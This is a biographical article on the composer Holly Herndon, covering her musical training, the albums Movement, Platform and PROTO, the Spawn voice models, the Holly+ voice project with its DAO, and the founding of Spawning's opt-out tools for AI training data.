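# Holly Herndon: composer, AI artist and co-founder of Spawning

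## Musical training and the first albums, 1980 to 2015

Holly Herndon (born 1980) is an American composer and artist who lives in Berlin and makes nearly all her work with her partner, the British artist Mat Dryhurst. She first became known for music for the computer-processed voice, and since 2015 she has also built her own AI models. An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules someone has written out. The examples, which can be recordings, images or texts, are called the dataset or training data. During training, the program produces an output, a procedure measures how far that output is from the examples, and small adjustments to the numbers inside the program bring the next attempt closer. Companies have filled most of the large datasets with material from the internet, usually without asking the people who made it, and artists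 have been arguing with them about it since. Herndon was already recording her own examples, and sometimes composing them, when she joined this argument. She explained in Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice* that she regards making the dataset as part of the artwork. She therefore faced the question of whose work goes into a model as a practical matter before it became a political one for her. In 2022 she and Dryhurst co-founded Spawning, a company that gave artists tools to find their work in training data and withdraw it.

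### Tennessee and Berlin

Herndon grew up in Johnson City, in the religious north-east of Tennessee. She told Warren (2014) in a public conversation, *Holly Herndon*, that her musical training there included guitar lessons at church, piano lessons, the youth and adult choirs, and All-State Choir, a competition that selects singers by how well they sight-read. This training left her comfortable writing for other singers. Writing for instruments still made her nervous, because a composer has to know, for example, how far a trombonist's arm must travel between two notes. She told Kretowicz (2012), in *Computer Love*, that she couldn't do anything with computers throughout college and was probably just scared.

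Short biographies give conflicting dates for her years in Berlin, and some of the dates cannot be right. LAS Art Foundation's *Holly Herndon* dates her arrival to 2012, when she was living in San Francisco. Stanford Arts' *Holly Herndon*, a university notice from 2012, places her in the Berlin scene for the previous five years, most of which she spent in California. Her own interviews are more consistent. Dummy's *Holly Herndon interview* mentions a class trip at 16, when she first heard Eurotrance, and an exchange year at 18. She told Warren that her long stay lasted from 2003 to 2008. There were thus three visits, the first two in the later 1990s, and profiles that describe her growing up in the city's techno clubs as a teenager seem to have combined them.

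During the long stay she worked in clubs and at a music placement agency, and toured with the electroclash band Electrocute under the name Holly Doll. Then she burned out on clubbing and drifted towards noise and improvised music. She took a master class with the vocal improviser Lauren Newton, who made students stand up and perform without preparation. It terrified her, but she doubts that her track "Breathe" would exist without it. She also took contrabass lessons because she believed that a serious composer had to play an orchestral instrument, but her teacher kept telling her how awful she was, she told Gibb in *It's A Body Thing*. She downloaded SuperCollider, a text-based programming language for generating sound, and tried to learn it alone. She got nowhere because she had nobody to ask and no background in programming, she told Tavella in *Holly Herndon*. German music institutions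 were also hard to get into, so she applied to Mills College.

### Mills College and Max/MSP

Herndon studied for a Master of Fine Arts in electronic music at Mills, in Oakland, California, from 2008 to 2010. Mills was a small women's college with a mixed graduate school and a long history in experimental electronic music; Pauline Oliveros and Morton Subotnick both worked there. Maggi Payne taught Herndon recording. Fred Frith's ensemble made her improvise on the laptop, which she disliked and learned from. Another teacher, John Bischoff, a founder of the early networked-computer band the Hub, changed her mind about the laptop. She watched him play one in a concert hall, before an audience that took it seriously, and stopped thinking she needed a contrabass.

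Herndon learned Max/MSP because Mills alternated it with SuperCollider each semester, and she arrived in a Max semester. Max/MSP is a visual programming language in which the user places boxes on the screen and draws lines between them. Each box has one job, such as taking in the microphone signal, delaying it or shifting its pitch. The resulting diagram, called a patch, runs while the musician plays, so a singer can hear her altered voice almost at once. Herndon spent a long time building an enormous performance patch. Then the test version of Max for Live appeared, which let users add small patches to single tracks in the music program Ableton Live, and it could do most of what she had been struggling to make her own patch do.

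In a January 2014 interview for the digital-art organisation Rhizome, she told Moss that this let her sing two octaves below her range on stage, or make her voice sound like a car crash or a rhythm section. She told McDermott, in *Refracting Sound*, that she could also sing for five minutes without taking a breath. She found this freeing partly because, in her view, men had produced most of the female voices on the radio to fit their own idea of how a female voice should sound.

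People at Mills kept telling Herndon that laptop music was "disembodied", since an audience sees no physical gesture and cannot tell whether the performer is checking email. Her master's thesis, *Embodiment in Electronic Music Performance* (2010), addressed this complaint. She told Gibb that a forearm moving a bow carries no more emotion in itself than a finger on a mouse pad. In her view, an audience needs to feel that it shares time and space with the performer and that the performance could go wrong. Her reasoning is persuasive up to a point, but her own solution, adding live singing to the laptop performance, conceded something to the critics.

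Herndon's thesis came with "195", a piece for vocal ensemble and live processing that won her the college's Elizabeth Mills Crothers award for composition in 2010. At one point two sopranos whispered into their microphones, and the loudspeakers carried the sound to the back of the hall. Listeners thought people were talking behind them and turned round to glare. Two years later Herndon still liked some of the writing but thought the electronics were underdeveloped.

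### *Movement*

Herndon began her first album towards the end of her time at Mills and continued it at night and on weekends while she developed interactive exhibits at a children's museum. Before finishing it, she released a cassette called *Car* in 2011, a 48-minute track of engine drones and radio static meant to be played in cars, where people still had tape players. The New York label RVNG Intl. released the album, *Movement*, in November 2012. She told The Line of Best Fit that much of the material was already a few years old by then.

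She made the album mostly alone, by setting up a process, feeding sound into it and waiting for something to work. When asked in 2014, she could not remember how she had made the track "Interlude", but she could explain "Breathe", which she built from the sound of her own breathing. Granular synthesis splits the recording into tiny fragments and replays them so that they overlap, delay lines repeat the sound after a pause, and a gate on the microphone triggers more samples when the input is loud enough. Nearly all the voices on the album are hers, but on "Dilato" she stretched and compressed the voice of the baritone Bruce Rameker in real time.

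Critics mostly liked *Movement*. KMUW (2012), a public radio station, praised it as an album that "erases the line between the classroom and the club", and The Quietus' *Holly Herndon — Movement* made much the same point about the dancefloor and academia. Herndon was less sure, and later told McDermott that the record still divided into experimental tracks and other tracks. Some listeners found it too technically precise to have any soul. In *Hyper-Personal*, she told Eede this complaint was funny because she considered the record very personal. She was more annoyed that reviewers compared her mainly with other women, including many who used no electronics.

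### Stanford

*Movement* came out just as Herndon started a doctorate in composition at Stanford. She enrolled partly because the university offered five years of income in return for coursework and teaching, and she had concluded that combining a full-time job with music left her no normal life. She also wanted access to the Center for Computer Research in Music and Acoustics, or CCRMA (pronounced "karma"), where engineers interested in music work alongside composers.

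CCRMA's founder, John Chowning, had discovered an efficient way for a digital machine to make rich sounds. When one simple tone varies the frequency of another very fast, the two produce a whole spectrum of new tones. Stanford patented this technique, FM synthesis, and Yamaha used it in the DX7 synthesiser. Herndon told Tavella that the patent, one of the university's most valuable, had come from someone messing around in a lab, and that this gave everyone after him confidence in experiments without a goal. Her adviser Chris Chafe, the centre's director, ran the centre in that spirit. Herndon could also book a spherical listening room with speakers even in the floor, equipment no independent musician could afford.

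Her own degree, however, was in the music department's composition track, which had a tradition of complex written scores. Brian Ferneyhough, who taught there, is famous for notation that pushes virtuoso players to their limits. Herndon said the track was an awkward fit at times. It is unclear how much of that came from the department. She told McDermott that her professors asked why she kept her pop and academic music apart, and that the separation was in her own head. She did meet resistance elsewhere, when the curator of a multichannel concert kept asking for her music without beats and she declined to play.

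### Mat Dryhurst

Dryhurst was born in Birmingham, England, in 1984, according to the Whitney Museum's *Whitney Biennial 2024* (2024). He worked on the business side of independent music, and told Martin (2015), in *Mat Dryhurst*, that he had worked for independent labels since he was 18, starting at the label run by the anarchist punk band Crass. Resident Advisor's *EX.351 Mat Dryhurst* also lists work with Southern Records, the label PAN and Gray Area, a San Francisco non-profit where he and Herndon tried to get artists and technologists talking. The couple met in Berlin and moved to the Bay Area in 2008.

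Dryhurst's main solo project of these years was Saga, software he launched in 2015 so that artists could host their own files and control what appeared on each site that embedded them. An artist could let a website show a track until it reached 10,000 plays, then remove it. Dryhurst said he did not care how many people shared a work, only where and how they shared it and who made money from it. This view anticipated much of the couple's later position on AI training. Saga also logged the internet address of every visitor, which Dryhurst admitted was "kind of a problem".

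Herndon and Mat Dryhurst were collaborating by 2012, though some biographies date their collaboration from 2013. Dzuverovic (2016), in *Holly Herndon*, records a joint performance with the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani in San Francisco on 28 April 2012. Herndon phoned members of the audience from the stage, then recorded their applause, processed it and played it back to them. Dryhurst also directed the video for the title track of *Movement*, according to XLR8R's *Holly Herndon “Movement”*. In *An interview with Mat Dryhurst* (2015), he explained that the two had used a joint name, Kairo, for a while for projects they shared equally, but people kept calling them by their own names.

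The albums carry only Herndon's name, and she usually starts each piece, but she and Dryhurst then pass files back and forth and remix each other's versions. Herndon told Tavella that they work better apart because they fight over the mouse when they share a computer. Dryhurst has an unusually exact ear for timing, and he objects to rhythms whose swing she likes. It took Herndon years to become this open to his changes. She used to declare parts of a track finished and forbid him to touch them.

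### "Chorus" and *Platform*

Herndon built "Chorus", the title track of a record that RVNG Intl. released in January 2014, from the output of a Max patch by Dryhurst. He called the patch "net-concrète", after musique concrète, the practice of composing with recorded sounds that Pierre Schaeffer began in the 1940s. It records the sound coming from a web browser, cuts it up and recombines the pieces. Herndon ran it during her daily browsing, including YouTube and Skype, and chose from the results. The fragments are easiest to hear at the opening and in the middle of the track, and she scattered more of them through the percussion. She treated her singing the same way, cutting herself off mid-word and then singing over the gap, so that one voice seems to break up over a bad Skype connection while another finishes the phrase.

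Herndon later told Scientific American that she was never one to sample and had always made her own sounds. That is hard to reconcile with "Chorus", which used audio from her own browsing. Much of that audio was presumably other people's, and she did not mention asking those people for permission to either Moss or Warren. In 2014 she was interested instead in who was watching whom.

Seven months before the song's release, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Herndon linked the song to the leaks, arguing that people had never been so intimate with their machines or had so much reason to distrust them. For the video, the Japanese artist Akihiko Taniguchi turned photographs of people's real desks and rooms into drifting 3D models. "I'm kind of already spying on myself in that one", she said in *An interview with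 Holly Herndon* (2015). Dryhurst began the software in 2012, so the leaks cannot have prompted the technique, but they gave a sharper meaning to recordings the couple were already making. "Home", from September 2014, addresses the NSA directly. Herndon wrote it as both a love song and a break-up song to the agent assigned to watch her. In the video, by the Dutch design studio Metahaven, logos from the NSA's internal documents rain down the screen.

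Both tracks went onto *Platform*, which RVNG Intl. and the larger British label 4AD released together in May 2015. After working alone on *Movement*, Herndon wanted other people in the work, and she made many of the tracks with Dryhurst. She and the singer Colin Self made "Unequal" over the internet in four days. Spencer Longo, an artist whose Twitter posts she admired, wrote the mock advertising copy for "Locker Leak". She wrote "Lonely at the Top" with the Berlin artist Claire Tolan. The track uses whispers and tapping to soothe a rich client who is sure they deserve everything they have. Such sounds are typical of ASMR, a tingling response that some people have to soft sounds. The Creative Independent's *On collaborating with machines and humans* repeats a description of *Platform* as the first commercial album with a track made to trigger ASMR. The record has very little synthesis. Herndon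 told Eede that most of it came from her browsing, her household, and her own and her collaborators' bodies, including a recorded Skype call in which she laughs like "a weird animal".

In the art journal *Afterall*, Dzuverovic admired Herndon for showing how she made her pieces and for giving other people room in them. But she thought it naive not to ask how far electronic music and design, however progressive, could serve the political aims around the album. The album drew on theorists who hoped to turn technology against capitalism. Herndon did say at the time that she was fantasising about collective action.

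From 6 August to 13 September 2015 the Kunstverein in Hamburg showed *everywhere and nowhere*, a 23.2-channel sound installation with videos that Herndon and Dryhurst made with Metahaven, Tolan and others. In May 2016 the couple and Self opened for Radiohead in Amsterdam, Paris and London.

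## Spawn, PROTO and the Stanford doctorate, 2015 to 2019

As late as 2013, AI tools played little part in Herndon's music, according to Jacobin's *Holly Herndon’s Revolutionary AI Music* (2024). Sources date the change to different years. She told Scientific American that she began experimenting with machine learning in 2015. In a statement for her label 4AD in late 2018, she wrote that she had spent two years building an ensemble that included an AI system, which points to 2016. A New York magazine article carried by REDEF gave the system's birthday as 21 June 2017. These dates can all be right if the first trials came in 2015, the ensemble in 2016 and the system itself in 2017.

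After touring *Platform*, Herndon moved back to Berlin with Dryhurst and immediately tried to start another album, but what she wrote sounded too much like *Platform*. The tours had also left her uneasy, because at electronic festivals she, Dryhurst and Colin Self were often the only people performing live, and at some shows even the lights followed the kick drum. She began to ask whether musicians were "automating ourselves off the stage", she told The Creative Independent, and *PROTO* started from that question. In Now Then's *Holly Herndon Coding the Voice of the Future*, she explained that group singing probably came before the AI, as she missed being in a studio with other people.

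A programme in honour of Beethoven, whose 250th birthday fell in 2020, funded the AI. *BeBeethoven*, published by the Berlin festival CTM, lists twelve fellows and, as main funder, the Kulturstiftung des Bundes, Germany's federal cultural foundation. CTM invited Herndon and Dryhurst to work on extending the human voice with new technology. Herndon told Tavella that the three-year grant paid for the hardware and for the time of Jules LaPlace, an artist and programmer who handled all the software. Dryhurst complained in The Berliner's *AI trickiness* that artists who want to work with AI almost always depend on corporations, a dependence the grant let the couple avoid.

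They built a gaming PC in their studio and called it Spawn. The couple had already used the name in an unpublished prequel to *Blade Runner*, in which a scientist and her daughter Spawn let inhuman intelligence develop in its own way. Herndon calls the system "she" and an "AI baby". She told The FADER (*How Holly Herndon and her AI baby spawned a new kind of*, 2019) that she does not consider it conscious, and that the baby metaphor suited something that depended entirely on what people fed it. Spawn was a computer on which LaPlace ran several quite different methods, though the metaphor makes it sound like a single character that grew up.

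### Three methods

The first method was style transfer, which comes from image processing. A program adjusts a new picture step by step until it resembles one picture in content and another in texture. It can make a portrait look like a Van Gogh, for example. To use the method on music, the team turned recordings into spectrograms, which are pictures of sound that show time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and loudness as brightness. The program altered the spectrogram, and the team converted it back into sound.

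For about six months the results were scratchy and much alike. Part of the reason may be that a spectrogram of this kind usually leaves out the exact alignment of the sound waves, so the software has to guess it when turning the spectrogram back into sound. Herndon calls this stage TensorFlow, after the code library the team used, but the trouble probably lay in the technique, since that library can run many kinds of model. Dmitry Ulyanov, who had published code for audio style transfer, had the same trouble and called his own attempt a partial failure, according to CDM's *Jlin, Holly Herndon and Spawn find beauty in AI’s flaws*.

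The team then switched to SampleRNN, a method that Mehri and colleagues had published in 2016, as the *'AI music' directory* records. Digital audio is a long list of numbers, called samples, that measure the sound wave tens of thousands of times a second. SampleRNN works directly on this list instead of on a picture of the sound. During training, it learns which number is likely to follow the ones before it. To make new sound, it picks a likely next number, adds it to the list and repeats the process.

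This produced the first result Herndon liked, a garbled imitation of her voice that became the album's opening track, "Birth". LaPlace had set the computer to post each finished file in the group's chat, and the group was usually unimpressed. On "Birth" the voice keeps getting stuck on vowels. A held vowel is nearly the same wave repeated many times, so the most likely continuation is more of the same, and the model can take a while to move on. Herndon enjoyed hearing this logic. She also heard words she had never spoken, one of them obscene.

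The third method modeled one particular voice and needed much more audio. Herndon recorded hours of speech and singing from TIMIT scripts, lists of sentences chosen to cover every sound of a language. One of her lines was "Alfalfa is healthy for you." The team combined the trained network with WORLD, a vocoder, which is a program that takes a voice apart and rebuilds it. WORLD separates pitch, the resonance of the mouth and throat, and breathy noise, so software can change each one independently. The model could then take in someone else's sound and return the closest match it could make in Herndon's voice. CDM, which checked the details with Dryhurst, reported that the process still used style transfer, so the team had kept some of its work from the first six months.

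### "Godmother"

Jlin, a producer from Indiana, makes intricate music that grew out of footwork, a very fast Chicago dance style. At dinner in Berlin, she declared herself Spawn's godmother, and Herndon replied that Jlin would then have to teach it her production skills. The team tried several techniques that failed before giving the voice model Jlin's stems, the separate tracks that make up a piece. The result, "Godmother", came out in early December 2018 as the album's first single.

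The piece sounds like frantic beatboxing. Herndon had never beatboxed for the training data, and she was horrified and amused when she heard it. She told New York magazine that a snare drum starts with a sharp burst of energy that fades quickly, and that the closest sound in recordings of her speech is a consonant such as "T". The model therefore put a "T" where Jlin had put a snare. Dryhurst guessed more generally that the network had learned from the stops and starts in her speech. Herndon tried to sing the piece but could not, because it is too fast.

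In her statement for 4AD, Herndon wrote that the piece "was generated from silence with no samples, edits, or overdubs". This seems to mean that the program synthesised every sound instead of pasting in recordings, though Jlin's tracks supplied the rhythm and Herndon's voice the material. Dryhurst called the beatboxing a decision Herndon would never have made. "Decision" overstates what the program did, which was to match one sound to another, but nobody planned the result, and the team chose the single because of it. CDM pointed out that the training and adjusting took more human work than an ordinary track would have.

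### The ensemble and the audience

Herndon told The FADER that AI made up only about 20% of the audio on *PROTO*. Most of the rest is people singing. The ensemble had 14 members, including Herndon's two technical collaborators and, by her count, Spawn, according to Loud and Quiet's *AI is not going to kill us; it might make us more human*. They met every week or two in the couple's loft in Kreuzberg, and Herndon cooked for them.

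Herndon would bring a simple score, record the singers, process the recording on her computer and then rewrite the score. Sometimes she asked the singers to copy what the computer had done. Stine Janvin, for example, learned to sing the wailing line behind "Frontier", which began as the output of a granular synthesiser, the kind of tool Herndon had used on "Breathe". Once the group had rehearsed a piece, Herndon hired a studio for the final recording. The mixing engineer Marta Salogni had the difficult job of making voices in a room, digital instruments and Spawn's low-quality audio sound as if they belonged together.

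"Frontier" opens with two verses in the style of Sacred Harp, a tradition of communal hymn singing from the American South. Its notation uses differently shaped note heads to help people who cannot read music find the intervals. Singers sit in a square facing one another and sing at full strength, with the melody usually in the tenor and the altos in a range they can belt. Evelyn Saylor, an ensemble member who also sings with a Sacred Harp group, taught the others the vocal delivery and helped Herndon get the harmony right.

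Herndon explained in Herndon, Nixdorff and Zong's *Version Space* (2020) that she wanted to write her own hymn, pay singers to perform it and sample that instead of an old recording. Her cautionary tale was "Return to Innocence", a worldwide hit by the German group Enigma. The group had used a Taiwanese couple's recording of an indigenous drinking song, assuming it was free of royalties, and had to settle with them out of court. Herndon also had a musical reason, since the intervals in a recording of several voices are already fixed, which limits how far a composer can change the pitch and still fit it to new harmony. Five years after she made "Chorus" out of whatever played in her browser, she had become much stricter about where her material came from. She and Dryhurst were also starting to use the word "spawning" for the machine-learning equivalent of sampling, in which a computer extracts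 the logic of a sound and makes new sound with it, possibly without infringing copyright.

Herndon applied the same rule to the training data. She told Vice, in *Holly Herndon's New, AI-Spawned Album Is Full of Humanity*, that she wanted a small dataset from people who knew they were training a model and whom she could credit. Most of it came from the couple and the ensemble, but audiences also contributed. On 6 April 2018, Herndon and Dryhurst gave two performances of *Deep Belief*, billed as the first "Spawn Training Ceremony", at Berlin's Martin-Gropius-Bau exhibition hall. They performed in the ISM Hexadome, which Electronic Beats described as a structure with six screens, more than 50 loudspeakers and room for about 150 people. About 300 members of the public took part, which would match two full houses.

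Singers led the audience through chants and exercises, with instructions on the screens. People sang, recited texts, clapped, snapped their fingers and tapped their keys on beer bottles. The percussive sounds worked best because the model responded well to sudden changes in energy. It handled echo poorly because it could not separate a sound from its reverberation. LaPlace told SPIN's *The Artists Using Artificial Intelligence to Dream Up the Future of Music* (2019) that the mass finger-snapping made a "cloud of sound" no single person could produce. The model's version matched the original quite well by mathematical measures but not to the ear.

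Herndon wanted the ceremony to show people that training an AI means making audio files and giving them to a program. She admitted to The Berliner that recording an audience was already an ethical question. Dryhurst replied that the data did not identify or categorise anyone, and added that he kept being surprised by how readily people gave information away. His defence is rather weak, since his own observation suggests that people's willingness doesn't prove much. Still, the people in the Hexadome knew what they were contributing to, unlike most people whose work ended up in commercial datasets.

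### Why Spawn stayed off the stage

The ceremony also got around the problem that Spawn was too slow to perform, because making the dataset was the one part of the work that people could do live. Spawn took one to twenty minutes to process material, while Herndon's method on stage depended on singing into a computer and hearing the result at once. She compared the wait to the early days of computer music, when composers handed in punch cards and came back a day later for the sound.

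In spring 2019 the team was still trying to build a real-time version of Spawn, and SPIN expected it to debut with the ensemble in New York. Herndon had told Tavella that the tour would start without Spawn if necessary, because she refused to play back recordings and pretend they were live. By her last concert before the pandemic, in Amsterdam in February 2020, the sound quality was still not good enough.

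At each show, an ensemble member taught the audience a line and recorded them singing it back. Herndon hoped to turn each recording into a model, so that she could one day sing with the voice of, for example, the crowd from the 2019 Sónar festival in Barcelona. This was hard because a crowd sings in several ranges at once and partly out of tune. Herndon and her partner worked with group voices again in their later choral models.

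### Performer or composer

Most AI music of the time imitated written music. The composer David Cope had done this since the 1980s with programs that produced convincing imitations of Bach and Mozart. Newer systems usually learned from MIDI files, which record what notes to play and when, but contain no sound. Herndon found this approach boring and gave several reasons, some of which could be right even if others are wrong.

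One of Herndon's objections was that a system trained on Bach produces more Bach. She worried that a culture that hears only its past can't imagine a different future. A model of her own earlier style, she said, could never have written "Frontier", because she had never written anything like it. She went further and told New York magazine that an AI "can never go outside the canon" it learned from. "Godmother" is some evidence against this, since a model trained only on her voice did something with it that she had never done. Her complaint is stronger as a criticism of what people were asking these systems to make. She conceded to Tavella that a model's analysis of existing music might teach composers something about their own habits, though she had not yet seen this happen.

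Her other main objection is about permission. In Stereogum's *Inhuman After All*, she said that dead composers cannot opt in, and imagined someone giving Aretha Franklin's voice new songs that Franklin might never have approved of. This objection is about training data, so it applies to sound as much as to scores. The band YACHT used a Google model to generate melodies from its own 82 songs. The duo DADABOTS used a version of SampleRNN, as Herndon had, but trained it on other bands' metal records.

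Herndon treated Spawn as a performer. She wrote the music and decided its form, and the system supplied sounds that she could keep, cut up or discard, much as she might use a singer's improvisation. This kept her in charge of the work she enjoyed. It also left the singers and the system's flaws audible. She argued that a MIDI score played through a digital instrument sounds clean however badly the AI worked, whereas the rough audio on *PROTO* showed how limited the technology still was. Shortly before releasing "Godmother", she wrote on Twitter that "collective intelligence" was a more useful term than AI because the systems consisted largely of other people's labour and data.

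### Release and reception

4AD released *PROTO* on 10 May 2019. Two of its 13 tracks, "Canaan" and "Evening Shades", are recordings of training sessions. Reviews averaged 82 out of 100 on Metacritic, and DJ Mag ranked it sixth among its albums of the year. SPIN's *Holly Herndon's PROTO Finds the Empathy and Artistry in A.I* called it "remarkably human at every turn" and said that songs such as "Alienation" worked even for listeners who knew nothing about the concept. Loud and Quiet found the album uncomfortable in places and "Godmother" wilfully ugly. In a master's thesis at McGill University, Ogilvie-Hanson (2020) discussed *PROTO* alongside an album by the producer SOPHIE as music that extends what a voice and a body can do.

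Some coverage gave the AI too much credit. Vice attributed "pants and sighs" on "Extreme Love" to Spawn, but Herndon had told Tavella that Spawn is not on the track, on which her niece reads a text by the artist Jenna Sutela. New York magazine called *PROTO* the first pop album to feature an AI. That claim depends on a narrow definition of pop, because in 2018 the London composer Ash Koosha had released an album by Yona, a virtual singer with AI-generated lyrics and voice.

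The sleeve blends the faces of Herndon and her collaborators into one portrait but carries only her name. When Stereogum asked about this, she joked that she was a megalomaniac, then said that a new name would mean starting again with the music industry. She tried to make up for it by naming everyone's contribution. The compromise is reasonable, though odd for an album so concerned with credit.

### The doctorate

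Herndon defended her thesis in spring 2019, during the album's publicity campaign. SPIN, Stereogum, The Creative Independent and the Goethe-Institut's *I see machine learning along a continuum* described her doctorate as a PhD, as many biographies still do. Stanford's catalogue lists Herndon's *PROTO* (2019) as a thesis for a DMA, or Doctor of Musical Arts, submitted to the Department of Music with Chris Chafe as adviser. A DMA is a full doctorate, but the candidate earns it with compositions and a written thesis about them. Herndon submitted the album, two performance pieces (*Deep Belief* and "Chain Opera") and an analysis. Several articles say the degree came from CCRMA, which is a research centre within the department.

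The thesis covers the expressive possibilities and ethics of machine learning in music, drawing on theories about the origins of song. Herndon also describes how AI challenges ideas of individual and collective authorship, and of ownership. She told Stereogum that April that many people's work and intelligence go into training a model, but whoever owns the model owns all of it. Sampling at least had laws, she said, though singers whose voices everyone knew from samples had never been paid. There was no legal framework for programs that could extract the essence of a voice, like the one Herndon had just made.

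## Holly+ and Spawning, 2020 to 2026

In May 2020 Herndon and Dryhurst launched *Interdependence*, a podcast in which they interview people working in both art and technology. By then they were also interested in blockchains, public records that many computers keep jointly so that no single company controls them. In 2021 they used one in an experiment addressing the problem of ownership that Herndon had raised around the release of *PROTO*.

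### A voice for public use

Herndon opened Holly+, an AI model of her voice, to the public in July 2021. Anyone could upload a recording of up to five minutes to a website and get back a version in her voice. She and Dryhurst built it with Chris Deaner and Yotam Mann of Never Before Heard Sounds, a company that made AI music tools for web browsers, according to The Fader's *Holly Herndon on the power of machine learning* (2021).

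The developers trained the model on several hours of Herndon's isolated vocal tracks (Cotton and Tatar, 2023, *Caring Trouble and Musical AI*). From these it learned her timbre, the quality that makes a voice and a trumpet sound different on the same note. The model kept the pitches and rhythms of an uploaded recording and generated new audio in Herndon's timbre. For example, a guitar part would keep its chords and timing but sound something like a small choir singing in her voice.

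The website worked only on finished recordings. For live use, the couple turned to another company, Voctro Labs, which trained a model that could turn a singer's voice into Herndon's in real time. Herndon had never got this to work with Spawn. The Catalan singer Maria Arnal and the vocal duo Tarta Relena helped premiere the model at the 2021 Sónar festival in Barcelona. Herndon told Scientific American that when Dryhurst tested it, she heard her own voice with a British accent and had to leave the room. The model had changed the sound of his voice but not his pronunciation.

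The new idea in Holly+ was to give everybody the model of Herndon's voice. "Godmother" had already shown that a model could perform someone else's music in her voice, and Dryhurst told Art Basel that training a machine to sing as her was not novel.

### Official and unofficial Hollys

Herndon also wanted to share control of the voice and the income from it. She set up a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members vote with tokens recorded on a blockchain. She planned to give the tokens, called VOICE, to collectors of her art, friends and family of the project, and artists chosen to make new work with the model. According to Tavella, hundreds of people had a share in its governance.

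An artist who wanted official approval submitted a work through an auction site. The members judged whether the work would "contribute to the value of the voice", in the words of The Quietus' *Holly Herndon Launches AI Twin, Holly+*. If they approved, the organisation could sell it as an NFT, a blockchain token that certifies ownership of a digital item. The artist would receive half the profit and Herndon 10%. The Quietus reported that the members would divide the remaining 40%, but Herndon wrote on the Holly+ auction site that it would go to a common treasury to pay for new tools. The first items on sale were two machine-learning models, one of her speaking voice and one of her raw singing voice.

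Nobody needed this approval to make or release music with Holly+. Artists kept the rights to what they submitted and could put it on an album without crediting Herndon, although she said she would appreciate credit. The members could certify a recording but not block its release. Tavella said the advantage of certification was being able to dismiss an offensive recording as unofficial. That works only with listeners who check whether a recording is certified, which someone fooled by a fake probably won't do.

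Herndon kept the exclusive right to use her physical voice as she liked during her lifetime. She also thought that, in the distant future, a group of supporters might look after her digital voice better than an heir who did not know her standards. Cotton and Tatar doubted that people a century from now, with no living memory of her, could judge what she would have wanted. They also noted that the members stood to profit from what they approved, and that controversy increases sales.

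Cotton and Tatar mainly criticised the DAO for not decentralising very much. Herndon and the developers had already decided what went into the training data, how the model worked and the terms on which people could use it. Members got a vote mostly through money, friendship or Herndon's selection, and Cotton and Tatar could not find a list of members or the model's code. The criticism is fair insofar as Herndon had promised to decentralise decision-making, though it is hard to blame an artist for setting the terms on which strangers may use her voice.

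In 2022 Holly+ won one of the two Grand Prizes of the European Commission's STARTS Prize, which honours work combining science, technology and the arts. It came with 20,000 euros, and the jury chose from 1,499 entries from 96 countries, according to Waag's *STARTS Prize*. Ars Electronica's *STARTS Prize of the EU Commission for Holly Herndon* quotes the jury's praise for "a test of a decentralized and cooperative economic model". It names only Herndon as the artist, while the official entry, STARTS Prize's *Holly+*, also credits Dryhurst and their studio.

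### The founding of Spawning

Image generators soon raised the question of permission for artists who had never offered a model of themselves. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stability AI, then led by Emad Mostaque, released Stable Diffusion that August. Users found that they got the most striking pictures when they asked for a named artist's style.

Herndon announced Spawning on Twitter on 14 September 2022, in a post that DesignTAXI's *New Website Tells You If Your Images Have Been Fed* reproduces. She and Dryhurst founded it with Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner, who ran the software studio WolfBear. The four planned a standard called Source+ to let visual artists, musicians and writers opt into or out of AI training.

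The couple did not want to stop people from generating images. In Input's *This couple is launching an organization to protect artists*, Dryhurst said he was worried about living, mid-career artists with a distinctive style, not about Rembrandt, who was dead and thoroughly canonised. He did not want to build tools for "copyright hell" and expected more artists to opt in than out once AI companies treated them with respect. Herndon wanted people to understand that spawning differs from sampling, so that they could discuss how to handle it "fairly and with excitement".

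For *PROTO*, the couple could ask people for permission first. By the time Spawning began, others had already collected billions of images without asking, so the most it could offer most artists was a way to object afterwards.

### From a search to an opt-out

Spawning's first tool was the website Have I Been Trained?, which let people search LAION-5B, the dataset from which Stability AI drew the training images for Stable Diffusion. LAION, a non-profit, had published it as a table of about 5.8 billion rows. Each row gives an image's web address, its caption and a few details such as the probability that it has a watermark, but not the image itself.

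Programmers compile a table like this by extracting image links from huge archives of web pages. A company that wants to train a model then runs a program that downloads each listed picture from its server. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains why this makes it hard for artists to find their work. They cannot see what the table includes without opening its links, and the table has no column for the page where each link appeared, so information about the owner and the licence is lost.

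Have I Been Trained? displayed the pictures behind the links. An artist typed in keywords or uploaded an image, looked through the matches and marked her own work as opted out. Spawning checked the claim by hand and added the image's web address to its Do Not Train Registry. AI developers could connect their download software to the registry to identify which addresses to leave out. Companies that didn't consult the registry could still download the picture.

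The registry recorded web addresses because there was no effective way to ban every copy of an image at once. If a fan had posted a painting on five sites, the artist might have to find five links. Spawning automatically added exact duplicates, but a cropped or altered version could still get through. It also offered a browser extension for marking stray copies, and let website owners register a whole domain, including its music and text. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* compared the company's methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another might cover. The dataset search covered only images, so it could not find music.

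Spawning raised $3 million in a first investment round led by the venture capital firm True Ventures and announced on 3 May 2023, according to the funding database StartupIntros. The company also developed Kudurru, a tool meant to identify programs collecting images from websites and to block or misdirect them.

### The eighty million

In December 2022 Stability AI promised to exclude opted-out images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* reported that Mostaque said there was "no legal reason" to do so, but that he was curious how models trained on different data would differ. Dryhurst admitted that Spawning could not enforce anything completely, because anyone could collect images from the web. He was counting on the cooperation of a few large organisations whose models most people would use.

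The deadline for opting out was 3 March 2023. Days later Spawning announced that it had collected opt-outs for 80 million artworks, although HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says* quotes an announcement with a slightly lower figure. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) lists just over 40,000 works, about one in 2,000, from individual artists using the website Have I Been Trained? and more than 79 million from partners such as the portfolio site ArtStation and the stock-image company Shutterstock.

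Headlines that credited artists with removing 80 million images were misleading, because platforms had excluded some of the images by default. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* pointed this out despite its headline. The total was only about 3.5% of the 2.3 billion images on which Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion.

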